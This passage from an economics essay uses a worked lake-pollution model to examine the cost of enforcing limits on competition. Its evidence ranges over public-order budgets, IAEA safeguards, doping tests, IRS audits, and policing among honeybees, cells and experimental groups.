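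North's own measure is wider still. He and John Wallis counted the resources used to make and protect exchanges rather than to produce things, so their transaction sector includes lawyers, bankers and salespeople as well as managers and police. Econlib reports that North put such activity at half of US output. That is far too high as an estimate of enforcement, since it includes work such as helping a customer find a coat. It is better read as an upper bound, because most of the cost of enforcement falls within it.

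### What governments spend

Measuring enforcement by government budgets avoids the problem of deciding what a manager does. According to Eurostat's *Government expenditure on public order and safety* (2025), governments in the European Union spent 1.7 per cent of GDP on public order and safety in 2023. Police, including border and coast guards, accounted for 0.9 per cent of GDP, courts for 0.3 per cent, and prisons and fire services for 0.2 per cent each. Without fire services, the total is about 1.5 per cent. More than two-thirds of the money went to wages, so most of this spending pays for guard labor.

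Spending varies widely among countries. Romania spent 2.7 per cent, Sweden 1.4 per cent, Denmark 0.9 per cent and Ireland 0.8 per cent. The ranking by guard labor is very different, so whether Romania looks heavily policed depends on the measure. It tops the European list for public order spending, but in 2000 supervisors made up only about 2 per cent of its employment, one of the lowest shares among the 27 low- and middle-income countries that Bowles and Jayadev compared. In Estonia the share was nearly 13 per cent.

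Public budgets leave out private guards, who made up 47 per cent of all American guards and police in 2002, compared with 28 per cent in 1890. They also leave out locks, alarms and the hours firms spend complying with rules. The guard labor measure omits most of these items too, because Bowles and Jayadev could find no data on them. Both measures therefore understate the cost of enforcement.

Armies cost more than police. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person. This was 2.5 per cent of world GDP, up from 2.2 per cent in 2016. EU governments spent 1.3 per cent of GDP on defence in 2023, according to Eurostat, which brings their total spending on police, courts, prisons and armed forces to about 2.8 per cent.

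It is hard to say how much of the military share counts as enforcement. Armies enforce a limit on competition between states when they deter invasion. But they also carry out invasions, and much of what one state spends only cancels what its rival spends. Bowles and Jayadev quote John Stuart Mill, who in 1848 lamented how much of the world's effort and talent people employed "in merely neutralizing one another". Such spending is better described as the cost of having no effective limit. The military share can also change quickly. By SIPRI's estimates, Ukraine spent 3.7 per cent of its GDP on its military in 2016 and 40 per cent in 2025, when it was fighting an invasion that nobody had managed to deter.

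### The budget of a single limit

All these figures cover thousands of rules at once. The clearest budget for enforcing a single limit is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors carry out checks, known as safeguards, that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million (roughly $200 million) a year to nuclear verification, which is 39 per cent of the IAEA's operating budget. The world spends about the same amount on its armed forces in forty minutes.

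In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites. Its verification budget works out to about €57,000 per activity. This figure is rough because the budget also covers work away from the sites and excludes voluntary contributions, which provide some of the agency's money.

The IAEA says it already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material, and it expects rapid growth as countries build more reactors. Its secretariat proposed a budget that kept up with prices, but the member states held it at the same number of euros, which cut the proposal by 3.8 per cent a year. The European Union supported the flat budget, though it warned in *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that repeated budgets of this kind amount to real cuts and that safeguards will probably need more money. In *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, it reported that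 states still owed €124.2 million of their contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total.

An inspectorate's budget covers only part of the cost of enforcing a limit. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, states also keep accounts of their nuclear material, plant operators prepare for visits, and intelligence agencies look for undeclared facilities. The IAEA can report a breach but has no force of its own, so the governments that impose sanctions bear the cost of punishing a state. Within a country, a competition authority that takes a price-fixing cartel to court similarly relies on judges and bailiffs paid from another budget.

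The IAEA's cost is also low in large part because of what it polices. Making material for a bomb takes rare substances and large, conspicuous plants, and 1,300 sites is a small number for the whole world. Enforcing a limit on something any workshop could make would take far more inspectors to reach the same probability of detection.

### What one more limit would cost

If a country spends 2 per cent of its GDP on enforcing a thousand rules, another rule wouldn't necessarily cost a thousandth of that. In the lake example, forty visits a year are enough to stop dumping, because a breach gains 4 and the inspectorate can collect 10 from anyone it catches. Suppose the producers also agree to ban fine-meshed fishing nets, which would gain each user 2. An inspector who is already at the plant can check the nets at no extra cost. A producer who thinks only about nets would expect to lose 4 for a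 gain of 2, so forty visits are more than enough to deter him, and the second limit appears to be free.

But a producer who breaks both limits at once gains 6 and still has only 10 to lose. At a detection probability of 0.4 he expects to lose 4, so he comes out ahead. Deterring him takes a probability of 0.6, which means 60 visits. The net ban therefore costs 20 a year, half as much as the original limit, even though checking the nets takes no time. If producers could pay 15, the original 40 visits would deter both breaches and the ban would be free. If the new limit were instead on night fishing in open water, the inspectorate would have to buy boats, which might cost more than everything it spends now. In all three cases the average before the new limit is the same 4 per cent.

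Existing limits are also a biased sample. People tend to adopt rules they can afford to enforce and give up on the others, so the average comes mostly from the cheaper ones. Limits that a society considered and rejected would probably have cost more to enforce, but no budget shows how much.

A low share is also ambiguous. It may mean that breaches go unpunished, that the threat of punishment is so credible that the enforcer seldom has to act, or that ordinary people do the enforcing, in which case the statistics don't count their time. Bowles and Jayadev suggest, for example, that an American whose neighbours hold a noisy party is more likely than a Swiss person to call the police instead of the neighbours.

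A high share of guard labor is not in itself a sign of waste. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, a government acting for property owners raises taxes to pay for guards until the property saved by the last unit of tax equals the profit lost to it. This resembles Becker's rule for choosing how many offences to permit. If governments came close to that point, a country with slightly more guards would grow at almost the same rate as one with slightly fewer, so Bowles and Jayadev expect no particular relation between guard labor and growth. But they say a country whose people follow the rules more willingly has an advantage, because it can put more of its labor into production.

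## Evasion and the rising cost of keeping a limit

Forty visits a year keep the lake clean only if the producers do nothing to mislead the inspectors. Evasion is effort spent on making a breach harder to detect or punish. It differs from legal avoidance, in which a producer rearranges his business so that the rule no longer applies to him. If the limit forbids dumping untreated waste in the lake, a producer who does so at night evades it, while one who dumps into a river that feeds the lake avoids it. The second producer may do as much harm, but he risks no fine, so extra inspections don't deter him, and the producers would have to change the rule to stop him.

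Both responses use up resources, including the productive work that people give up to get round a prohibition. Parker (2007) points out in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* that this lost work is hard to observe but may be large in total.

### How hiding makes deterrence more expensive

In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), the economist Arun Malik modelled offenders who can pay to lower their chance of being fined. He called this avoidance, but it is evasion in the sense used here. Higher fines give offenders more reason to pay for concealment, so Malik concluded that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible.

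Suppose a producer on the lake can spend 1 on concealment and halve the chance that the inspectors catch him. At 40 visits, someone who dumps openly gains 4 and expects to lose 4. Someone who hides his dumping pays 1 for concealment and expects to pay 2 in fines, so he comes out 1 ahead. To deter him, the inspectorate needs a detection probability p, for open dumping, such that

1 + (p/2) × 10 ≥ 4

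So p must be at least 0.6, or 60 visits. At that level nobody dumps or hides anything, but the possibility of hiding still costs the producers another 20 a year.

If the hundred producers keep paying for only 40 visits, they all dump and hide it. They lose 400 to dumping, 100 to concealment and 40 to inspection, which leaves 460 between them. With no limit they would earn 600. A smaller fine would do less damage. Concealment halves a producer's expected fine, so it is worth its cost only if the expected fine without it is above 2. With 40 visits and a fine of 4, everyone would dump openly and the producers would earn 560. Raising the fine to 10 without adding visits doesn't reduce dumping, and it adds 100 in concealment costs.

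Malik also found that evasion gives the enforcer a reason to separate offenders into types when deterring all of them is too expensive. For example, the ten old plants that gain 7 by dumping still dump at 60 visits, and together they spend 10 a year on hiding it. The inspectorate could instead sell permits to dump for a little over 4. Ordinary producers wouldn't buy one, because they gain only 4 from dumping. The old plants would slightly prefer a permit to hiding if the inspectors watched the other ninety plants marginally more closely, which takes about 55 visits. The permits would therefore save the 10 spent on hiding and about five visits.

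How far evasion undermines Becker's case for rare inspections and huge fines depends on how concealment works. If concealment halves the risk of being caught, whatever that risk is, then making the fine ten times larger and inspections ten times rarer changes neither the expected fine nor the value of hiding. But if spending 1 on concealment always cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, the size of the fine matters. With a fine of 10, concealment saves 0.2 in expected fines, so it isn't worth buying. If producers could pay a fine of 100, it would save 2, and every dumper would buy it.

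### The violators who remain

Some producers can hide their dumping better than others. Suppose fifty plants are on deep water, where a hidden pipe costs 1 and halves the chance of detection, and fifty are in the shallows, where any pipe is in plain view. At first all of them dump openly, and 40 visits find 40 dumpers. Then the shallow-water producers stop, while the deep-water producers lay pipes and keep dumping. Of the next 40 visits, 20 go to deep-water plants and find 10 dumpers. Recorded breaches have fallen by three-quarters, but dumping has fallen only by half. If the deep-water producers then get so good at hiding that a visit detects only one dumper in ten, the inspectors find 2. They can truthfully report a 95 per cent fall in recorded breaches, even though half the plants still dump.

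In deep water, where inspectors' visits still find half the dumpers, a producer who dumps earns about 7.0 a year after paying for concealment and fines, compared with about 6.0 for a producer in the shallows who keeps the limit. If earnings decide who expands, the lake gradually fills with producers who are good at hiding their dumping. Hardin feared that appeals to conscience would select against conscience, and weak inspection can select for skill at evasion in the same way.

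This makes a falling number of violations hard to interpret. The International Weightlifting Federation (IWF, 2026) reports that its anti-doping programme found 28 positive samples in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, although it tested more lifters in 2025 than in 2024. Fewer lifters may be doping, or those who do may be harder to catch. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure of doping that doesn't depend on catching lifters.

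### Doping tests and doping surveys

A ban on doping is a limit on competition, because if every athlete took a drug, all would bear its health risks and none would gain an advantage. Laboratories analysed 256,770 samples worldwide in 2022, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reports in *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2024). The total rose by 12.5 per cent in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, and by another 3.2 per cent in 2024, according to Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*. That makes about 298,000 samples in 2024.

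Very few doping tests are positive. The French agency AFLD's *Activity Report 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 0.78 per cent worldwide in 2024 and 0.82 per cent for the agency's own programme in 2025. China's agency, CHINADA (2026), reported 28 violations from 29,007 tests in 2025. Ireland's programme cost just under €3 million in 2024 for 2,029 tests, or nearly €1,500 each. The one violation reported that year came from an event the year before, according to The Irish Times' *Sport Ireland carried out 2,029 anti-doping tests in 2024* (2025). A positive test costs very roughly €190,000 at the Irish cost per test and the worldwide rate.

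The best-known estimates of how many athletes dope come from two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about it. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past year. Nobody else could know which question an athlete had answered. But about a third got the harmless question, and half of those would truthfully answer yes, so about 17 per cent of all answers would be yes even if nobody doped. The excess over 17 per cent gives the estimate of how many did.

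The resulting estimates were 43.6 per cent at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games. Drug tests at the same events were positive in 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of cases, according to the review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported much lower estimates of doping, 21.2 and 10.6 per cent, from a second survey at the same events. Athletes read four statements about a birthday and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. Each birthday statement is true half the time, so the average should be 2 if nobody dopes and higher if anybody does. The averages were about 1.8 and 1.9, which taken literally would mean a negative number of dopers. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked one of the lower answers at random. Ulrich and colleagues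 assumed instead that athletes had left out some true statements, by accident or on purpose, and calculated from the same answers that at least 36.7 and 39.9 per cent had doped.

As a control question, athletes at the Pan-Arab Games were asked in the same way about vitamins and other supplements. Only 8.6 per cent appeared to use them, while other research puts the figure for elite athletes at around 70 per cent, which counts against the lower estimates of doping. However, Petróczi and colleagues found that most studies of this kind put doping between 0 and 25 per cent. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those studies mostly covered less competitive events. They stand by their estimates of at least 30 per cent at the World Championships and 45 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games, but say these figures can't be used to judge doping today.

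Even on the lower estimates, the share of athletes who doped was about forty times the share of positive tests at the World Championships, and three times the share at the Pan-Arab Games. The survey covered a whole year, while a test can detect only what is in the body on the day, so these ratios don't give the probability of detection. Athletes can evade detection by stopping in time to pass the test, which is why agencies test so much outside competitions.

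Enforcers don't expect to end evasion completely. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said in November 2026 that doping, like crime, will never disappear. The agency's board approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, 8.5 per cent above the forecast for 2026 (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). Some of the extra money is for science and for investigations, which can catch athletes whom tests miss.

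### Unpaid tax and the return on audits

Tax is a limit on competition to the extent that a firm that evades it can undercut one that pays. The American tax authority, the IRS (2024), projected that people and firms paid $696 billion of their 2022 tax late or not at all. It expected to collect $90 billion of that eventually, leaving a net gap of $606 billion, or about 13 per cent of all tax owed. This was still the latest official figure in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

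The gap includes evasion, honest mistakes, and $94 billion that people declared but didn't pay on time. It leaves out legal avoidance because it counts only tax that people legally owe. In *Tax Fraud* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated deliberate fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year.

The IRS reported that people had paid about 85 per cent of their tax voluntarily and on time, the same share as before. The estimate stayed steady largely because the IRS took the behaviour it had found in audits for 2014 to 2016 and applied it to the incomes of later years, so a real change in evasion after 2016 would hardly show. The agency also says it lacks the data to fully cover foreign income, digital assets and some other areas, which a careful evader might use.

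On average, audits recover much more than they cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) used the IRS's internal accounts to calculate the full cost of in-person audits of people who filed returns for 2010 to 2014. Auditors' hours on cases made up only a fifth of that cost. Each dollar spent initially brought in $2.17. The return was $0.96 for taxpayers in the bottom half of incomes and $6.29 for the top 0.1 per cent, although auditing someone in that top group cost about three times as much.

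Boning and colleagues studied audits that the IRS had assigned at random and found that people paid more tax for at least 14 years after an audit. This extra tax was worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. If audits mainly taught people to hide income better, their payments would have fallen. Additional audits also cost less than the average one, because some of the IRS's costs are fixed. With both effects included, another dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, and a dollar spent on the bottom half brings in about $5.

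Most of this money only moves from taxpayers to the government, so society doesn't gain $11 from every dollar spent. Boning and colleagues estimate that raising a dollar through extra audits costs taxpayers $1.13 if they are just below the top 1 per cent and $1.40 if they are in the bottom half, including the trouble of the audit.

The United States has since cut back on tax enforcement. Staff who audit returns and collect tax fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion in a year, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*. Audits of partnerships fell by 76 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and the economist Natasha Sarin says in NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) that the top 1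 per cent of earners account for about a third of the tax gap. The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that technology is helping the agency choose audits more efficiently.

Total tax payments still rose by 13.2 per cent between 2023 and 2025. That is weak evidence that the cuts are harmless, because incomes also grew and the later effects of an audit take years to appear. If the missing audits would have changed behaviour as much as those Boning and colleagues studied, the $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue will lead to a further loss of about $11 billion.

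### The regulatory dialectic

So far the rule has stayed fixed. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, the economist Edward Kane (2011) described how rules and responses change together, which he called the regulatory dialectic. A regulator makes a rule, and the firms it burdens look for ways around it and lobby against it. The regulator then writes a new rule, which Kane expects firms to challenge in turn. On the lake, when the producers forbid dumping from pipes, some dump from barges. When they forbid that too, some send their waste up the river, and the next rule has to cover the river.

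Almost any history of regulation fits this cycle, so the cycle alone predicts little. Kane made a more testable claim in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*. He hypothesised that bank managers adapt faster on average than the agencies that supervise them, and that rapid change widens the gap because firms then respond sooner and regulators later. If he is right, the same budget buys less compliance when innovation is rapid, even if the inspectors are as honest and skilled as before.

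The delay matters because avoidance is profitable until the new rule takes effect. If a new method of avoidance appears every ten years and the regulator takes two years to respond, the limit holds for eight years in ten. If a new method appears every three years and the regulator takes three years to respond, the limit never holds.

### Fruit flies and the P element

Evolution has produced a similar race inside genomes. A transposable element is a stretch of DNA that can copy itself to new places in the genome, which helps it spread through a sexually reproducing population even when it harms the animals that carry it. Biologists first detected one such element, the P element, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, because it caused defects in the offspring when males carrying it mated with females that lacked it. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central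 to the evolution of cooperation*, report that American populations of the fly evolved a way to silence the P element with small RNA molecules in less than 40 years.

Silencing can spread because flies without the damage leave more offspring, so here selection favours the enforcer. The inspectors on the lake have no such advantage unless someone rewards them for catching dumpers.

The P element has since entered a related species, *Drosophila simulans*, where it causes deformities and sterility, though several strains already seem able to silence it. The plant *Arabis alpina*, by contrast, appears to have lost effective control of one class of transposable elements, and its genome now contains more DNA from such elements than related species have in their entire genomes.

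A lack of visible conflict in a genome can be as misleading as a low count of positive drug tests. Selfish elements often occur together with the genes that suppress them, and biologists may discover the conflict only when they cross populations that have long been separated. In the genome, however, the lack of visible conflict can mean that enforcement is working.

### When the race settles

A race between hiding and finding can end because further hiding stops being worthwhile. Suppose a producer on the lake can halve his risk as many times as he likes, and each halving costs c. After k halvings, he is deterred if

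ck + 10p/2ᵏ ≥ 4

When c is 1, it takes 60 visits to stop a producer who buys one halving and 80 to stop one who buys two or three. A fourth halving would use up everything he gains by dumping, so the number of visits settles at 80. This is twice the original number but still far below the 400 that the limit is worth.

Suppose that a new kind of pipe cuts c, the cost of each halving of the chance of detection, to 0.5. Even if inspectors visit every plant once a year, a producer can buy four halvings for 2, leaving a one-in-sixteen chance of a fine of 10, and come out about 1.4 ahead. If each visit has a separate chance of finding the pipe, deterring everyone takes nearly seven visits per plant, or about 670 a year. The producers would do better to give up the limit. Halving the price of concealment has raised the cost of enforcement more than eightfold. A modest invention in concealment or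 detection can decide whether a limit is worth keeping, because it changes how much further concealment costs compared with the detection needed to offset it.

A race can also settle because the enforcer tolerates some breaches. Geneticists who design gene drives, selfish elements meant to spread a useful trait through a wild population, worry that suppressor genes will stop the drives. Ågren and colleagues expect suppressors to spread quickly when a drive harms its hosts. A drive is most likely to last if suppressors rarely arise or if it harms its host less than suppression would. Transposable elements make up around half of the human genome, so a genome can work well without getting rid of them all.

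The cheapest way to enforce the limit is to make breaches easy to detect. Suppose chemical suppliers add a different dye to each plant's chemicals. A sample of lake water then identifies which plant is dumping, wherever its pipe is. If the dyes and sampling cost 20 a year, the scheme costs half as much as the original 40 visits. Producers could try to buy undyed chemicals, but inspectors can watch a handful of suppliers more easily than a hundred plants.

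Tax authorities use the same principle when they require employers to report what they pay. A worker who understates his wages contradicts a form that his employer has already filed. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that Americans report wages with 99 per cent accuracy but fail to report about 55 per cent of income that others rarely or never report, such as some farm and rental income. Employer reporting may not explain all of that difference, because people who want to evade tax have a reason to choose work that leaves no record. Extending the reporting to their trades might move some of them into other work instead of making them pay.

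## Mutual policing and the problem of who pays to punish

The hundred producers could try watching one another instead of relying on an inspectorate. Mutual policing, in which a group's own members enforce its limit, needs no salaries and uses what neighbours already know. But confronting a neighbour takes time and may provoke revenge. Suppose that stopping one dumper costs the producer who does it 1 a year. A breach costs the other 99 producers 8 between them, so the group gains far more than 1 from stopping it. But the producer who stops it recovers only his own share of the 8, about 0.08. Each of the 99 therefore does better to treat his own waste and leave the dumper to somebody else.

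This is second-order free riding, which means keeping the rule but leaving the cost of punishing to others. Unless somebody punishes the free riders too, a producer who keeps the limit but never punishes does better than a neighbour who also punishes. If more successful producers multiply faster, punishers become rarer, and dumping returns once too few are left. Yet insects, fish and even the cells of a body police one another, so something must make up for what punishers lose.

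### Frank's model

The biologist Steven Frank proposed an explanation in a brief note in 1995. A year later, Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, set it out step by step. Animals live in groups and share a resource. Each has a level of competitiveness, z, which wins it a larger share but damages the resource for everyone. Each also puts an amount a into policing, which suppresses competition throughout the group. The group averages are Z and A. An animal's fitness, roughly the number of offspring it can expect, is

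w = [A − ca + (1 − A) × z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

The first bracket is the animal's share of what the group produces. Policing controls a fraction A of the group's interactions, and animals share equally in those. In the rest, an animal's share depends on how competitive it is relative to the average. An animal loses c for each unit of policing it does. The second bracket is what the group produces, which falls as uncontrolled competition rises.

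The result depends on relatedness, r, which measures how closely an animal's genes match those of its group as a whole, including itself. In a group of clones r is 1. Among N unrelated animals it is 1/N, because each animal makes up that fraction of its own group.

Without policing, fitness is (z/Z)(1 − Z). An animal that becomes slightly more competitive gains a larger share, but the group average rises too, by r times as much, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. The gain and the loss balance when

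(1 − r)/z − 1 = 0

so competitiveness settles at 1 − r. The group then produces r, and each member's fitness is r. Ten unrelated animals therefore waste nine-tenths of what they could have had.

Now suppose that a rare mutant invests a little in policing. Everyone in its group is equally competitive, so its share is 1 − ca. The group's average policing is ra, and the mutant's fitness is

w = (1 − ca) × [1 − (1 − ra)(1 − r)] = r(1 − ca)(1 + a(1 − r))

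This is greater than r, the fitness of everyone else in the population, if (1 − ca)(1 + a(1 − r)) is greater than 1. For a small investment, that means

r < 1 − c

If policing has a cost of 0.5 and a mutant invests 0.1 in it, the mutant gives up 5 per cent of its share. Among ten unrelated animals, it raises its group's output from 0.1 to 0.109 and has a fitness of about 0.104, so it gains. In a group with a relatedness of 0.8, it raises output from 0.8 to 0.816 but has a fitness of only 0.775, so it loses. Close relatives already restrain themselves, which leaves policing little to improve. Competition among unrelated animals does so much damage that even a slight reduction is a proportionally large improvement.

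Second-order free riding persists in the model. The mutant's nine companions contribute nothing to policing and have a fitness of 0.109, which is higher than the mutant's. Policing spreads only because animals in all the other groups have a fitness of 0.1. It therefore needs many groups, with the better ones contributing more to the next generation. In a single lake with no rivals, a producer that polices has no such advantage to offset its loss.

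Once policing can spread, selection pushes it towards complete control. Competitiveness also rises, because animals put more effort into evading the policing. For ten unrelated animals and a policing cost of 0.5, it rises from 0.9 to 18, though the rise is smaller when competing is itself costly. Frank compares such animals to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes them explode at the surface. If anything similar happens among people, a group that suddenly loses its enforcers could end up worse off than one that never had any.

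Frank also worked out who polices when some animals are stronger than others. Suppose half the group has 7.5 per cent more resources than average, the other half has 7.5 per cent less, and policing costs 0.1 per unit. The stronger half then does about twice the average amount of policing and the weaker half does none. The stronger animals spend their surplus on policing until everyone has the same fitness, so in this case the free riders do no better than the police.

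### Doubts about policing among strangers

In Frank's equation, the cost of policing is a share of what the group produces. If competition has ruined the group, that share is worth almost nothing, so policing is cheapest where it is needed most. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, dropped this assumption and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. A simple change to the equation shows why. If policing costs a fixed amount ca however badly the group is doing, the mutant gains when

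r(1 − r) > c

With a cost of 0.09, relatedness has to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. For a hundred unrelated producers, relatedness is 0.01, so the cost has to be below about 0.01, whereas Frank's condition allows a cost of up to 0.99. The fixed cost seems more realistic for the lake because confronting a dumper is no easier when the water is filthy.

El Mouden and her colleagues also found that policing never becomes complete if it can't fully repair the damage selfishness does, and that policing is harder to evolve in large groups. But they found that it persists more easily than it starts, so a group that already polices may continue under conditions in which policing could never have begun.

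Brandvain and Wade, in *The evolution of competition and policing* (2007), rebuilt Frank's model with explicit genes for competition and policing, in families of full or half siblings. Within a family, selection always works against individuals that police, because their siblings benefit without having to police. Selection between families can favour policing, and for any given level of competition it does so about twice as strongly among full siblings as among half siblings. But half siblings evolve to compete harder, which makes policing more valuable to them. In the long run this effect is the larger one, which is consistent with Frank's result.

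Populations may never reach the long-run outcome. Mutations in the two traits have to occur in the right order, so the time needed is roughly one divided by the square of the mutation rate. If suitable mutations occur at a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 100 million generations. Until then, police can coexist indefinitely with what Brandvain and Wade call civilians, who put nothing into policing. The delay matters less for human groups, because people can copy a neighbour's rules without waiting for a mutation, but human punishers are still at a disadvantage within their own group.

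Policing can also pay off later instead of at once. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, modelled animals that expel selfish members at some risk to themselves and then live in a more cooperative group. If K is the weight of this second period relative to the first, and d is the cost of cooperating, policing spreads when

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

When d is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the limit on c is 0.8K. If the future matters twice as much, punishers can bear a c twice as large. This fits Hobbes's remark that confederates would cast out a man who breaks covenants, if they expect to stay together.

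### Honeybees and cancer cells

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Each worker would pass on more genes by laying, but if all of them laid eggs instead of working, the colony would die. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate that 54 per cent of workers would lay eggs if nothing stopped them. In colonies that have lost their queen, where policing ceases, about 40 per cent do. In colonies with a queen, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 do.

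The difference is largely due to workers eating one another's eggs. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so most workers are half-sisters. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) gives a worker's relatedness as 0.25 to the queen's sons and only 0.15 to other workers' sons, so a worker who eats a sister's egg makes room for a closer relative. Frank calculates that this advantage exists only if the queen has mated with more than two males. Workers also police in some species whose queens mate once, so kinship can't be the whole explanation.

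Policing removes about 98 per cent of workers' eggs, but also some of the queen's. When the queen's eggs stayed where she had laid them, workers mistakenly removed 9.6 per cent of those in male cells and 4.1 per cent of those in worker cells over two days. The queen soon replaced most of these, so the net loss was about 1.5 per cent in each case. Earlier experiments suggested that policing destroyed about half of the queen's eggs, but the experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. Policing may have a further disadvantage, because workers that police are less likely to lay eggs themselves (Narraway 2010, *The hidden cost of altruistic policing*).

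The cost stays this low partly because an egg can't run away or fight back. The worker who laid it usually suffers no other penalty, and none is needed, because the egg is almost certain to be found and losing it is enough to make laying not worthwhile. Over generations, workers evolve to lay fewer eggs, which leaves fewer to police. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that in a comparison of ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective.

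Bees also show that controlling access to a resource can be less wasteful than punishing those who take it. A female larva would often do better as a queen than as a worker, and in theory about half of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only one in 10,000 does, because adult workers give the others too little food. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, future queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so the adults can't control what a larva becomes, and up to 20 per cent become queens. The workers kill the surplus queens, but by then the colony has used resources to raise them.

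Animal bodies face the same problem with their cells. A cell that divides without restraint leaves more copies of itself, but if many do so the animal dies. Ågren and colleagues describe several defences: damaged or fast-dividing cells often kill themselves, some mutated blood stem cells turn into types that no longer divide, and the immune system destroys tumour cells. Elephants have several copies of the tumour-suppressing gene TP53, while humans have one, and elephant cells are much more likely than human cells to die after DNA damage. This may explain why elephants die of cancer less often than humans despite being much larger.

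A cell that enforces limits on competition by killing itself can no longer reproduce. Selection can favour this because the body's surviving cells pass on almost identical genes. A cell that fails to kill itself can multiply for a while, but its line normally ends when the animal dies. A facial tumour of Tasmanian devils outlives its host by spreading from one animal to another. It appears to succeed because the devils' immune genes vary so little that the animals fail to reject foreign tissue.

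Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life. They add that it evolves more easily when enforcers lose little by it, as when one party is much stronger or a majority acts together. Their survey can include only cases where biologists have looked for enforcement, and groups that never found a method they could sustain may not have lasted long enough to be studied. Enforcement can also break down in the species that are best at it. Some lines of honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, and these lines can destroy whole apiaries.

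### Experiments with people

Shared genes cannot explain why human strangers punish one another, but strangers may do so for their reputation or to improve a partner's future behaviour. Fehr and Gächter noted in *Cooperation and Punishment* (2000) that these motives could explain the punishment in an earlier experiment by Elinor Ostrom and others, in which the same people played together repeatedly.

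*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) removed that motive by putting 240 students into groups of four and reshuffling the groups every round, so that nobody met the same person twice. Each player had 20 units of money to keep or invest in a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 to each of the four members. If all four invested everything, each earned 32, but a player who kept everything while the other three invested everything earned 44. In six of the twelve rounds, players could then pay 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 3.

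Investment rose over the rounds with punishment and collapsed in those without it. About 84 per cent of the players punished somebody at least once, although they could gain nothing by it. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. If they are right, anger leads people to bear part of the cost of enforcement without calculating what they will get back.

Punishment was also wasteful, since each unit spent on it reduced the group's total earnings by four. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of ten rounds with games of fifty. In the short games, punishment raised investment but not earnings. In the long games, players earned more with punishment than without it, because the threat eventually became enough and they seldom had to carry it out. Similarly, the lake's inspectorate is expensive in its first year and cheaper afterwards.

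Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 students choose, in each of thirty rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose sanctions at first, but free riding soon ruined the group without sanctions, and its members moved over until it was practically empty. Most of the newcomers began to invest heavily, and many also began to punish. Once nearly everyone invests, there is little left to punish, so a second-order free rider, who invests but doesn't punish, saves almost nothing.

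This is a small-scale case of competitive selection of enforcers, and the stricter arrangement won, but under favourable conditions. Moving was free, and anyone who left the group with sanctions also lost the benefits of its members' restraint. By contrast, a producer who moved his plant to a laxer shore of the same lake would still enjoy the clean water that the others paid for.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, 2008) reports the results of a similar game with 1,120 participants in sixteen cities. In some cities, players often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was available, the average contribution was 18 units out of 20 in Boston and less than 6 in Athens. Punishment of cooperators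 was more common where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weak. So the power to punish doesn't guarantee that a limit will be enforced, even when people are willing to pay to use it.

### Neighbours who watch one another

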